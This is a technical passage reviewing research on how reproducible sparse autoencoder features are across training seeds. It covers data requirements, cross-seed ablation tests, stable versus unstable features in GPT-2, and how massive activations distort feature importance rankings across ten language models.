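The method comes from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper by the same two researchers and two colleagues. A language model judge receives the description and five short texts in random order, and answers 1 for each text that fits the description and 0 for each that doesn't. Some of the texts activate the feature and some don't, so a good description lets the judge tell them apart. Even a sensible description can fit a feature's activity only roughly, as one of the worked examples in the judge's instructions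 shows. Its description is "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position," and the correct answer is 1 for a text about a tight end and also for one about a tackle and a guard, but 0 for one about a defensive end.

For each feature, Paulo and Belrose used 100 texts that activated it and 100 that did not, so guessing which texts activated it would score about 0.5. The average score was 0.72, and half of the features scored between 0.62 and 0.80. Features that recurred in more runs scored higher on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one run also scored high.

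One run, for example, had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The matched feature in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10, and its description, about characters within longer, often non-English words, scored 0.56. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair because the first score was high and the second low, so it shows that such features exist but not how common they are. Most features with poor matches had low or average scores. The second run may represent these citations in some other way, perhaps with several features.

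In detection scoring, the judge decides only whether a whole text fits a description, so a description can score well without identifying the token on which the feature fires. An alternative called fuzzing marks particular tokens and has the judge decide whether they fit. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in automatic interpretability scores to choices in the scoring pipeline, so comparing 0.72 with a score from another study is risky. Heap and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, recommend always including a randomized model as a baseline, because high average scores alone do not show that an SAE has recovered features relevant to the language model's computation.

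### Why reconstruction needs less data

Longer training usually means more text as well as more steps. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The table gives their results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The values for loss recovered are for SAEs with 16,384 features and $k = 80$, and a value of 1 means no damage to the model's predictions.

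| Training tokens | Loss recovered | Same partner by encoder and decoder | Shared with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.979 | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 0.985 | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 0.985 | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| 500 million | 0.987 | (reference) | (reference) |

The SAE trained on a hundredth of the data came within 0.008 of the reference on loss recovered, but it shared almost no features with the reference. It left 0.021 of the loss unrecovered, about 60% more than the reference's 0.013. With 50 million tokens, the unrecovered loss was only about 15% more than the reference's, but more than 70% of the features were still not shared. The same gap between loss recovered and shared features appeared on Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, where BatchTopK SAEs trained on 50 million tokens shared 15% and 18% of their features with the reference.

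The gap makes sense because reconstruction error weights features by their contribution, while the sharing rate counts each one equally. Suppose a concept occurs on a fraction $p$ of tokens as a vector of length $c$, and its feature points at an angle $\theta$ to that vector. Even with the best possible coefficient, the feature leaves an average squared error of $pc^2\sin^2\theta$. For a concept on one token in 10,000 and a cosine of 0.7, that is about $0.00005\,c^2$. Thousands of rare features can therefore point in poor directions without adding much to the total error. Five million tokens contain about 500 examples of such a concept, while 500 million contain about 50,000, so training on the larger set provides far more examples for correcting the feature's direction.

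Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the two dictionaries converge as the amount of data grows, if four conditions hold. Both runs must have the same objective, the loss on the sample must approach the true average loss, training must get close to the lowest possible loss, and only one dictionary, ignoring the order of its features, may achieve that lowest loss. The first three conditions are enough for good reconstruction, but matching features also require the fourth. The fourth is doubtful for TopK, because Delisle and Tan proved that many TopK dictionaries can fit the same signal perfectly. If several dictionaries are equally good, two runs can learn different ones however much data they use. The proof covers only the limit of unlimited data, so it doesn't give the number of tokens needed.

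The sharing rates in the table may be higher than they would be between runs with independent seeds. Ghosh and colleagues list three example pairs of matched features from L1 SAEs, and in two of them the feature has the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs began with the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about a study that matched features between layers of Gemma 2, because all the Gemma Scope SAEs it used had started from the same seed.

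It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from more data and how much from longer training. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each selected activation once. But with batches of 2,048, 5 million activations give about 2,400 steps and 500 million give about 244,000, so the two statements can't both be true.

Their results are further evidence that a clear description doesn't indicate that a feature will recur. At $k = 80$, the automatic interpretability score was 0.815 with 5 million tokens and 0.821 with 500 million. The features from the smallest run were about as easy to describe as the reference features, even though hardly any of them matched a reference feature.

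### Removing a feature and its match

All these sharing rates come from comparing weights. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Karl Li instead uses an ablation test to compare what matched features do. Li applied the test to SigLIP and two settings of DINOv2. All the SAEs use an L1 penalty rather than the BatchTopK rule, which might have given less favourable results.

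To remove a feature, Li subtracts its contribution, $z_i d_i$, from the activation vectors at one layer and runs the remaining layers. If $\delta$ is the resulting change in the encoder's output, and $\delta'$ is the change from removing the match instead, the error over 500 images is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}$$

A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, so the difference between the two changes can be no more than half the size of the first. If both changes point the same way, the second can be from half to one and a half times as large as the first. If they are equally large, the angle between them can be at most 29 degrees. A match whose removal has no effect scores 1, and an equally large change at right angles to the first scores 2.

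In each of three settings, Li took 128 features from each of five SAEs and tested each feature against its matches in the other four, giving 2,560 pairs per setting. A match is strong if the encoder and decoder cosines are both above 0.7.

| Setting | Features | Active per patch | Strong matches | Pairs that pass | Strong matches that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 20% | 12% | 59% |
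| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 52% | 41% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 79% | 70% | 89% |

Every pair that passed had a strong match. The order of the settings by pass rate does not depend on the choice of 0.25 as the bound. Raising the bound from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the pass rate from 8% to 16% in the setting with the lowest rate and from 61% to 75% in the setting with the highest.

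Dictionary size again seems to matter. Li developed the test on DINOv2's layer 11 with 6,144 features, where 41% of pairs passed. Halving the dictionary raised this to 70%. Depth may not be the only cause of the low rate at layer 6, because its SAEs have by far the most active features per patch, and on Pythia more active features lowered the sharing rate. The SAEs also trained on patches from only 4,000 images, or about a million activation vectors for DINOv2, each used roughly 80 times. More images might raise all three rates.

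The controls make it unlikely that pairs pass by chance. When Li froze the second SAE's decoder at random directions, none of the 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. When he kept the trained SAEs but gave each feature another feature's match, none of 4,608 pairs passed. A feature might also recur only because the activations vary a lot in its direction. To test this, Li trained SAEs on random vectors with the same variances and correlations as the real activations. None of 2,560 pairs passed for SigLIP and one passed for DINOv2's layer 11, but he did not run this control at layer 6. Variance and correlation alone therefore do not explain why the sampled features recur. But the sample was random, so it may include few of the strongest features, for which this concern is most serious.

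The link between recurrence and reconstruction varied with the setting. In all five SAEs at DINOv2's layer 6, the features that passed in all four other runs explained more variance than any of 200 random sets of the same size. This agrees with Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that stable features carry most of the signal relevant to reconstruction. At layer 11 with the smaller dictionary, the passing features beat every random set in only one SAE, and in two others most of the random sets explained at least as much variance. More than half of the sampled features there passed in every run, so the passing features were no longer a small, strong group.

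### Why direction alone misleads

Two features can have the same decoder direction and still respond to different parts of an image. Li showed this by copying each SAE and reassigning its encoder patterns among the features without changing the decoder directions. Each feature and its copy had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed the test.

A formula shows what else has to agree. If the output error is replaced by the same error calculated at the layer where the features are removed, it equals

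$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the two decoder directions, and $r$ is the overall size of the match's coefficients relative to the first feature's. $\rho$ measures how closely the two sets of coefficients follow each other across image patches. It is 1 if they are exactly proportional and 0 if the features never fire on the same patch. If the directions are identical and the coefficients equally large, the error is 0.4 at $\rho = 0.8$, and $\rho$ must be at least 0.875 to keep the error at or below 0.25.

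The formula also implies that the usual threshold of 0.7 is loose. For given $c$ and $\rho$, the smallest possible error is $1 - (c\rho)^2$, so a pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 has an error of at least 0.51 at that layer, even if the two features fire in perfect proportion. Such a pair could pass the output test only if the difference had little effect on the later layers.

With stricter thresholds, directions are a good guide to whether a pair passes. Li predicted that a pair would pass if its decoder cosine was at least 0.96 and its encoder cosine at least 0.71. This rule was wrong for 2% to 3% of pairs in each setting, although at DINOv2's layer 6 it missed 53 of the 304 pairs that passed. A rule based on the layer formula made 23 to 34 mistakes per 2,560 pairs, compared with 57 to 86 for the cosines. Features that agree at the layer can still differ at the output, because later layers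 can amplify a small difference. One pair had a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451 on a new set of images.

A feature without a close match might also be split among several features in the other dictionary. To test this, Li fitted a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features to the first feature's contribution and removed that sum instead of the single match. This raised the number of passing pairs from 1,790 to 1,852 in the most favourable setting, but at most 11 of the pairs without a strong match passed in any setting.

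## What stable and unstable features contribute in GPT-2

Nine runs on Pythia showed that some features are much more likely to recur than others, but that was too few runs to measure the likelihood for each feature. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and estimated how likely every feature in a dictionary was to recur. They then compared the most and least reproducible features by how much they contribute, what they respond to and their directions.

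### Reappearance probability

All 96 are TopK SAEs with 16,384 features and $k = 64$, trained on the residual stream at layer 7. Each run used a billion tokens of web text in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. One SAE serves as the anchor. For each feature $i$ in the anchor, Gerasimov and colleagues count how many of the other 95 dictionaries contain a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7:

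$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95} \sum_{s=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{ \max_j \cos\big(d_i,\, d_j^{(s)}\big) \ge 0.7 \Big\}$$

The bracketed condition equals 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't, so $\hat{p}_i$ estimates the feature's reappearance probability, the chance that a new run will contain a match. A feature is stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95, which means at least 91 matches, and unstable if it is at most 0.05, which means at most four.

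The large number of runs makes these labels much more reliable. With two other runs, a feature with a 0.7 chance of matching in any given run would match in both about half the time and count as stable. With 95 other runs, the estimate of that chance has a standard error of about 0.05, so it would almost never reach 0.95.

The estimates have a large peak near 1 and a smaller one near 0. Their mean is about 0.75, well above the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found on Pythia with a stricter matching rule and a larger dictionary.

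About 52% of the features are stable and 10% are unstable. The other 38% lie between the cut-offs, and their average must be a little above 0.6 for the overall mean to be 0.75. The paper's separate comparison of layers gives 45% stable and 8% unstable for the same layer and dictionary size, so these shares could be off by several points.

### Firing rates

Stable features fire on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable features on 0.18%. Multiplying these rates by the size of each group implies that stable features fill about 38 of the 64 places on a typical token and unstable ones about 3. Stable features are also more likely to have very large coefficients when they fire, so their share of the squared energy is probably even higher.

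Firing frequency is nevertheless a poor way to tell the two groups apart. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* tested several statistics by how often each ranks a random stable feature above a random unstable one. On layer 6 of GPT-2, firing frequency did so 49% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A minority of very frequent stable features could raise the group's average without changing the typical ranking.

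A feature's average coefficient when active was a better guide, ranking the pair correctly 64% of the time on GPT-2 and 78% on Pythia-70M. On Pythia-70M, ranking by frequency was correct 61% of the time, and ranking by the error caused by removing the feature was correct 80% of the time. Dominance therefore helps predict recurrence, provided that the measure reflects how much a feature adds each time it fires.

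### Masking features in proportion to their activity

Removing 100 stable features should do more damage than removing 100 unstable ones simply because the stable ones fire more often. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore remove either $N$ random stable features or $4N$ random unstable ones, with ten random draws for each value of $N$. Based on average firing rates, $4N$ unstable features fire about 1.6 times as often in total as $N$ stable ones. The two groups would have equal total activity if the unstable features' coefficients were about 60% as large as the stable features' coefficients.

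They measure the damage by explained variance and by the rise in GPT-2's next-token loss when it runs on the masked reconstruction. Removing features usually shortens the reconstruction, and this alone could disturb the later layers, so they also run a version that rescales each masked reconstruction to its length before masking.

Removing unstable features reduced explained variance only slightly, while removing a quarter as many stable features reduced it much more. Loss followed the same pattern, rising modestly when many unstable features were removed and much more when fewer stable ones were. The paper plots these effects as curves without printing values, so it supports the direction of the difference better than any particular ratio.

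Each firing of an unstable feature seems to matter less than each firing of a stable one. Rarity alone does not explain the result, because the masked unstable features fire at least as often in total as the stable ones. The unstable features also do not seem to carry information that is small in squared length but important to GPT-2, because masking them should then have raised the loss more.

Only about 1,600 features are unstable, so the largest possible comparison removes all of them and 400 of the roughly 8,600 stable ones. Random draws are also weak evidence about the few features at the top of an importance ranking, where Delisle and Tan found that most do not recur.

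### Word fragments and phrases

To find out what the features respond to, Gerasimov and colleagues had the language model Qwen3-32B describe each one and used detection scoring to test the descriptions. The share of features with a perfect score was 4.5 times as large among stable features as among unstable ones. They then counted certain words in the descriptions that scored above 0.7:

| Word in the description | Reappears in under 5% of runs | 5–10% | 90–95% | 95% or more |
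|---|---|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 20.9% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 8.2% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 20.5% | 31.3% | 32.0% |
| "construction" | 0.8% | 3.2% | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| Number of descriptions | 1,020 | 220 | 1,053 | 6,547 |

One unstable feature responds to words that begin with "Tro" and another to words that begin with "Tor". Stable features include one for "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose and one for reflexive pronouns. Much of the change from unstable to stable features occurs at the lowest recurrence rates. Features that recur in 5–10% of runs are already five times as likely to have "phrase" in their descriptions as those that recur in less than 5%, although only 220 features fall in the 5–10% group.

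GPT-5 assigned 88 of 100 examples to the correct group using only the descriptions, after being given another 100 labelled examples with no explanation of the labels.

The token counts agree with this and don't depend on a language model's wording. Gerasimov and colleagues calculated the entropy of the tokens on which each feature fires, which is zero if the feature fires on only one token and grows as its firings spread over more tokens. Both stable and unstable features include some with low entropy and some with high entropy. Unstable features range from punctuation and formatting to short word fragments, while stable features range from single words or close synonyms to ideas that many different words can express.

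According to the paper, the test used 14 passages for each feature, 12 chosen because the feature was active in them and two chosen at random. A judge who always answered yes would then score about 0.86, so a score above 0.7 would not guarantee that a description is specific.

### Different axes for the same space

Unstable features could point in unrelated directions in every run, or they could be different ways of dividing up the same part of the activation space. A flat plane shows how the second case works. Suppose one SAE has two features in the plane, pointing east and north, and another has two that point northeast and northwest. The first SAE represents a point 3 units east and 4 north with coefficients of 3 and 4. The second represents the same point exactly, with coefficients of about 4.95 and 0.71. The two pairs of axes span the same plane even though no axis appears in both. (Points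 further to the east would need a negative coefficient for northwest, so a real SAE would need another feature there.)

In the plane, the closest axes are 45 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.707, which just counts as a match. Axes can overlap less in higher dimensions. In four dimensions, two sets of perpendicular axes can be arranged so that no axis in one has a cosine above 0.5 with any axis in the other. No feature would then count as shared, even though both sets span the same space.

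Gerasimov and colleagues tested for this in two steps. They began by asking how many dimensions each group of features really occupies, using the effective rank:

$$\text{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k\Big)$$

The singular values of a set of directions measure how far the set extends along each of its main axes, and $q_k$ is the $k$th singular value's share of their sum. Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, and two with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4. The comparison uses groups of equal size because a larger group can span more dimensions.

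| Reappearance probability | Effective rank ÷ 768 | Approximate dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | 0.587 | 451 |
| At most 5% | 0.649 | 498 |
| At least 95% | 0.808 | 621 |
| At least 99% | 0.804 | 617 |

They then took the leading axes of the unstable features in one run and measured how much of the squared length of another run's unstable features lies in the space those axes span. Those axes captured nearly as much as the second run's own leading axes. In a related test, a simple classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their directions in one dictionary worked almost as well on another. Its F1 score was about 0.7, compared with 0.18 for labelling every feature unstable when a tenth of them are.

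The shared space is low-dimensional only compared with the stable features' space. A random 450-dimensional space would capture 59% of any set of directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so a high overlap at that size is weak evidence. It is more convincing that the two curves are close when only a few leading axes are used, and that the classifier works on other runs.

Because the space is this large, its features can also fail to match between runs. Directions are nearly as unlikely to match by chance in 450 dimensions as in 768, so two runs could fill the same space with thousands of directions and have hardly any in common.

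*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* found that, in Pythia-70M, features that do match also tend to fire on the same tokens. The median correlation between their coefficients was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for a feature's second-best match. The paper also found that features with close neighbours in their own dictionary recur more often than isolated ones. This contradicted its original hypothesis, which was that crowded features would recur less often because a crowded region gives the axes more room to rotate. Crowding alone therefore doesn't show that a group of features is an arbitrary division of a shared space.

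### A synthetic test of the explanation

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a shared low-dimensional space is enough to cause instability. They built artificial activations from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Twenty of the directions lie in one plane, and the other eighty are unrestricted. Each activation is the sum of eight randomly chosen directions. They then trained TopK SAEs with $k = 8$ on these activations, using several seeds.

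The SAEs recovered the 80 unrestricted directions almost perfectly in every run. The learned features for the other 20 had a reappearance probability of about 0.25, and most did not align with any true direction. As a group, though, they overlapped across runs clearly more than random directions would.

Free rotation within the plane can't fully explain the 0.25. A random direction in a plane has a one-in-four chance of lying within 45 degrees of a given direction. If another run had 20 features in random directions in the plane, the chance that none of them lay within 45 degrees would be $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. The learned features must therefore point well out of the plane or be fewer than 20, which suggests that they mix the plane's directions with others.

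When exactly one unstable feature was active, Gerasimov and colleagues added the SAE's reconstruction error back to that feature's direction. The corrected vectors tended to cluster around the true directions, and replacing the unstable features with the cluster centres brought the dictionary closer to the truth. The method requires the number of directions to be set in advance, and retraining the encoder around the new directions did not improve explained variance. Still, the choice of axes in this example was not arbitrary, because there was a correct set that the SAEs missed.

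### Pooling the stable features

Stable features can be identified across runs, so Gerasimov and colleagues could build a dictionary from them. They pooled the features of several SAEs, leaving out any whose cosine similarity with a feature already in the pool was 0.7 or more. They then kept the 16,384 features with the highest reappearance probability and trained the resulting dictionary briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

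The pooled dictionary explained nearly as much variance as the original SAE. A dictionary built from the least probable features did worse than a randomly initialized SAE given the same short training. Stable features dominated the selection with only a modest number of source SAEs, but even that many multiplies the compute needed for training.

On standard tests, the pooled dictionary was about as useful as an ordinary one. Its average description score was 0.850, compared with 0.818 for the ordinary dictionary, and probes that use a single feature had an accuracy of 0.673, compared with 0.656. It did slightly worse on two tests of whether removing 20 features has a targeted effect on what a classifier can detect, scoring 0.258 compared with 0.269 on one and 0.090 compared with 0.107 on the other.

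The brief training also made some of the selected features less reproducible. In one example, every feature began with a probability of about 0.3 or higher, and some ended below that. Because this training rewards better reconstruction, Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the less stable directions can help with reconstruction.

### BatchTopK and other sparsity rules

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the stability measurements for other kinds of SAE on the same layer. One of these, HierarchicalTopK, trains a single dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of $k$.

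| Sparsity rule | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |

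BatchTopK and TopK are practically identical at $k = 64$, so letting tokens share a budget doesn't make the dictionary more or less dependent on the seed, at least on this layer. It seems reasonable to expect the other findings to carry over to BatchTopK, though the masking, description and geometry results all come from TopK SAEs.

The L1 penalty nearly eliminates unstable features, but it leaves 16.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8% for TopK at about the same sparsity. JumpReLU has a third as many unstable features as TopK and explains as much variance, though it uses 93 active features to TopK's 80. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* reports a modified TopK SAE that improves both reconstruction and stability, so training a single dictionary may not require trading one for the other.

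The unstable share depends on the layer at least as much as on the rule. With TopK and 16,384 features, it falls in GPT-2 from 21.9% at layer 4 to 3.1% at layer 10. This drop would fit the descriptions if later layers keep less information about spelling, but the paper doesn't test that explanation.

### Noise, rare concepts or a choice of axes

Unstable features are unlikely to be pure noise, because different runs put them in the same space and training moves a pooled dictionary back towards less stable directions. As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The stable share collapsed, which shows a lack of reproducible structure, even though many of the features still received high-scoring descriptions. The researchers therefore recommend stability as a "practical faithfulness filter and null check" in their conference abstract. Filtering by stability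 would remove the unstable features, but it wouldn't show that they are meaningless.

Rarity is also a weak explanation for instability on GPT-2. A feature that fires on 0.18% of tokens fires 1.8 million times in a billion tokens of training, which should be plenty to learn its direction. Training on 10 billion tokens still left about 8% of the features unstable. Ghosh and colleagues and *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* both found that short training can cause instability, but on GPT-2 the unstable share levels off, which suggests that something else keeps the last 8% unstable.

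The tail in SigLIP 2 may have a different cause. By the rough estimate given earlier, a typical feature there fires only a few dozen times across all the embeddings, so a shortage of examples is a much more plausible problem for its yak and valentine features than for GPT-2's feature for words that begin with "Tro".

The evidence from GPT-2 best fits the explanation that different training runs learn different axes for the same space. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) gives a general reason to expect this. If a concept occupies a curved or multidimensional region, several sets of directions can cover it equally well, and each run may learn a different set. Gerasimov and colleagues note that their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

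The choice of axes may not be arbitrary. *Beyond SAEs* proposes that part of the disagreement between seeds comes from the encoder, which estimates all the coefficients in a single step and often gets them somewhat wrong. Its alternative solves for each input's coefficients separately before every dictionary update, and the resulting dictionaries agree more across seeds in both vision and language models. If all the sets of axes were equally good, there would be no obvious reason for more accurate coefficients to increase agreement. Some of the unstable features may therefore be poor approximations to directions that a better method would find every time, as in the synthetic example.

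## How massive activations distort the ranking of features in ten language models

On GPT-2, masking stable features does more damage than masking unstable ones, but Delisle and Tan found that the features ranked most important are mostly unstable. Of the 50 features with the highest ablation importance, about 47 have no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 in a random 50. This happens because a few extremely large values in the model's activation vectors dominate the variance that an SAE learns to reconstruct.

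### A few very large numbers

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a number in an activation vector a "massive activation" if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median size. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest number was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. On a short sentence, at most four of about 40,000 numbers were massive. They always occupied the same two positions in the vector and appeared only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. In GPT-2, they appeared only on the first token.

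These numbers barely depend on the text, but the model needs them. Setting the four numbers to zero in LLaMA2-7B cut its average accuracy on five sets of questions from 69% to 37%, while fixing them at their usual values left accuracy unchanged. They therefore act like a constant that the network stores on a token with little meaning of its own.

The constant affects attention, the step that moves information between tokens. Later layers give most of their attention to the tokens with massive activations, which researchers call attention sinks. According to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), an attention head that attends to a sink adds almost nothing to the other tokens, which in effect turns the head off.

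Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations to one or two early feed-forward blocks, the parts of a layer that process each token separately. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the large values persist until a late block cancels them by adding nearly equal values of opposite sign. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the fourth and fifth of 28 layers write the values and the last two remove them. Researchers often train SAEs on the middle layers, where the values are at full size.

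### Why one direction holds most of the variance

A small share of tokens is enough to dominate the variance. Suppose activation vectors typically lie a distance of 1 from their average, and the same vector of length 50 is then added to 1.4% of them. The variance along the added vector's direction is 0.014 × 0.986 × 50², or about 34.5, and all the other variation adds up to about 1. The first principal component (PC1) then holds 97% of the variance. GPT-2 closely matches this example. About 1.4% of its tokens have unusually long vectors, PC1's share is 97%, and Delisle and Tan's error figures imply a length ratio of about 47.

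Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a related result without subtracting the average. If one token has a squared length of $M$ and the squared lengths of the others sum to $R$, a single direction accounts for at least $M/(M+R)$ of the total squared length. They also tested the cause in LLaMA3 8B by removing the first feed-forward block's output for the first token. That token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, and no direction became dominant.

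Across the models Delisle and Tan studied, PC1's share ranges from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Excluding the first token of each text lowers it from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen it only drops to 99.7%, so some of Qwen's other tokens must have massive activations too.

The share also depends on how researchers divide their text. Delisle and Tan ran each WikiText entry separately and cut it off at 128 tokens, which makes first tokens fairly common. For a published SAE on Pythia-160M, they measured a PC1 share of 88% on 128-token texts and 33% on 2,049-token texts. The figures for GPT-2 could therefore be much lower in a study of long documents.

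### The 50 most important features

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with $k = 64$ on the middle layer of ten language models, usually with five seeds. Each dictionary had four times as many features as the activation vector has dimensions. They ranked all live features by ablation importance and counted how many of the top 50 had a match in another run.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Sharing rate, whole dictionary | Sharing rate, top 50 |
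|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% |
| GPT-2 | 97% | 46.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 66.2% | 39.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 62.9% | 6.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 96% | 62.4% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 93% | 49.0% | 13.0% |
| Pythia-70M | 82% | 47.0% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 58.1% | 87.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 58.1% | 92.0% |

In Qwen, GPT-2 and the three larger Pythia models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features fail to recur, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. In the two Gemma models, by contrast, the top features recur much more often than the rest. In the tenth model, Llama-3.1-70B, the sharing rate is 38% for the top 50 features and 56% for the dictionary, based on two seeds.

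PC1's share predicts most but not all of these differences. Llama-3.1-8B has about the same PC1 share as GPT-2 but a far higher sharing rate at the top of the ranking. Delisle and Tan attribute this to Llama's massive activations being concentrated on the first token. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2's PC1 also nearly disappears when the first token is left out.

The effect is limited to the top of the ranking. In GPT-2, the sharing rate among the top 150 features is 46%, about the same as in the whole dictionary. Among the top 300, it is 60%. Across all features, importance and recurrence have a weak positive rank correlation in every model (0.11 to 0.19), which is consistent with the masking experiments. But researchers who trace how a model produces an answer often select features by their ablation effects, so they mostly use the top of the ranking.

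The strongest features in SigLIP 2 recurred almost perfectly, though that ranking used mean activation and a different kind of model.

### How cancelling features rebuild PC1

If a token's activation vector extends 100 units along PC1, a single feature that points exactly along PC1 can reconstruct that component with a coefficient of 100. Two features that point only partly along PC1 can also reconstruct it.

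A feature's alignment is the squared cosine between its direction and PC1. If both features have an alignment of 0.1, each unit of coefficient adds √0.1, or 0.316, units along PC1 and √0.9, or 0.949, units perpendicular to it. If the perpendicular parts point in opposite directions, they cancel. Each feature has to contribute 50 units along PC1, so each needs a coefficient of 50 / 0.316, or 158.

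When two features each contribute 50 units along PC1 and 150 units perpendicular to it in opposite directions, their perpendicular parts cancel. Removing one feature takes away 50 units along PC1 and leaves 150 perpendicular units that the language model would never otherwise receive. The squared error is 50² + 150² = 25,000, while removing both features gives only 100² = 10,000. Ablating one feature at a time therefore inflates the importance of both.

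The sideways direction is arbitrary, so it can differ between training runs. If the sideways directions in two runs are at right angles, a feature from one run and a feature from the other have a cosine of √0.1 × √0.1 = 0.1. This is far below the matching threshold of 0.7, even though both features help rebuild the same signal.

Unlike TopK, an L1 penalty favours the single feature, because that feature's coefficient is 100, while the pair's coefficients sum to 316. In general, features with alignment $a$ need coefficients that sum to at least $100/\sqrt{a}$, a bound that is smallest when $a = 1$.

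Delisle and Tan found features of this kind in all ten models and call them tiles, because several of them together cover PC1. Each dictionary has between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of its live features, with a minimum alignment of 0.01 or 0.03. Between 0% and 2.6% of the tiles recur in another run, while features with lower alignment recur at the normal rate. Five of the ten dictionaries also contain one or two features with an alignment of at least 0.6, and these recur in every run. The tiles' share of total ablation importance is 2 to 66 times their share of the dictionary, with the lowest ratios in Gemma.

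The number of tiles seems to depend on $k$, the number of features that can fire at once. On GPT-2's longest activation vectors, about 63 of the 64 active features have an alignment of at least 0.01, and the dictionary has about 65 tiles. Halving $k$ cut the number of tiles to 35, but doubling $k$ raised it only to about 70. Doubling the size of the dictionary left it almost unchanged, at 64.

Earlier work had found signs of the same structure. Gao and colleagues noticed that their TopK SAEs on GPT-2 always learned a feature for the first token, apparently always paired with a second feature pointing in almost exactly the opposite direction. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports similar pairs among features active on a large share of tokens.

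To check that cancellation causes the damage, Delisle and Tan split the contribution of each top-50 feature into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it, and removed each part separately. They did this one feature at a time and, in Qwen, also for all 50 at once. The table gives the rise in Qwen's cross-entropy, in nats (the unit for losses based on natural logarithms).

| Part removed | Sum of 50 separate removals | All 50 removed together |
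|---|---|---|
| Whole contribution | 5.50 | 5.65 |
| PC1 part only | 0.28 | 4.43 |
| Sideways part only | 5.07 | 1.98 |

Nearly all the damage from removing features one at a time comes from losing their sideways parts. When the features are removed together, many of the sideways parts cancel and most of the damage comes from losing PC1, as expected from the example with two features. In GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Pythia-1.4B, removing only the sideways part of single features also reproduces at least 88% of the damage, compared with 78% in Pythia-6.9B and 71% in Llama-3.1-8B.

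### Errors that explained variance hides

PC1 also distorts the usual score for reconstruction. Delisle and Tan use "content" for everything in the activation vectors outside PC1, and content FVU for the fraction of that variance that an SAE fails to explain. If $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance, the overall score is a weighted average:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

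SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and the total is about $(1 - w_1)$ times the content FVU.

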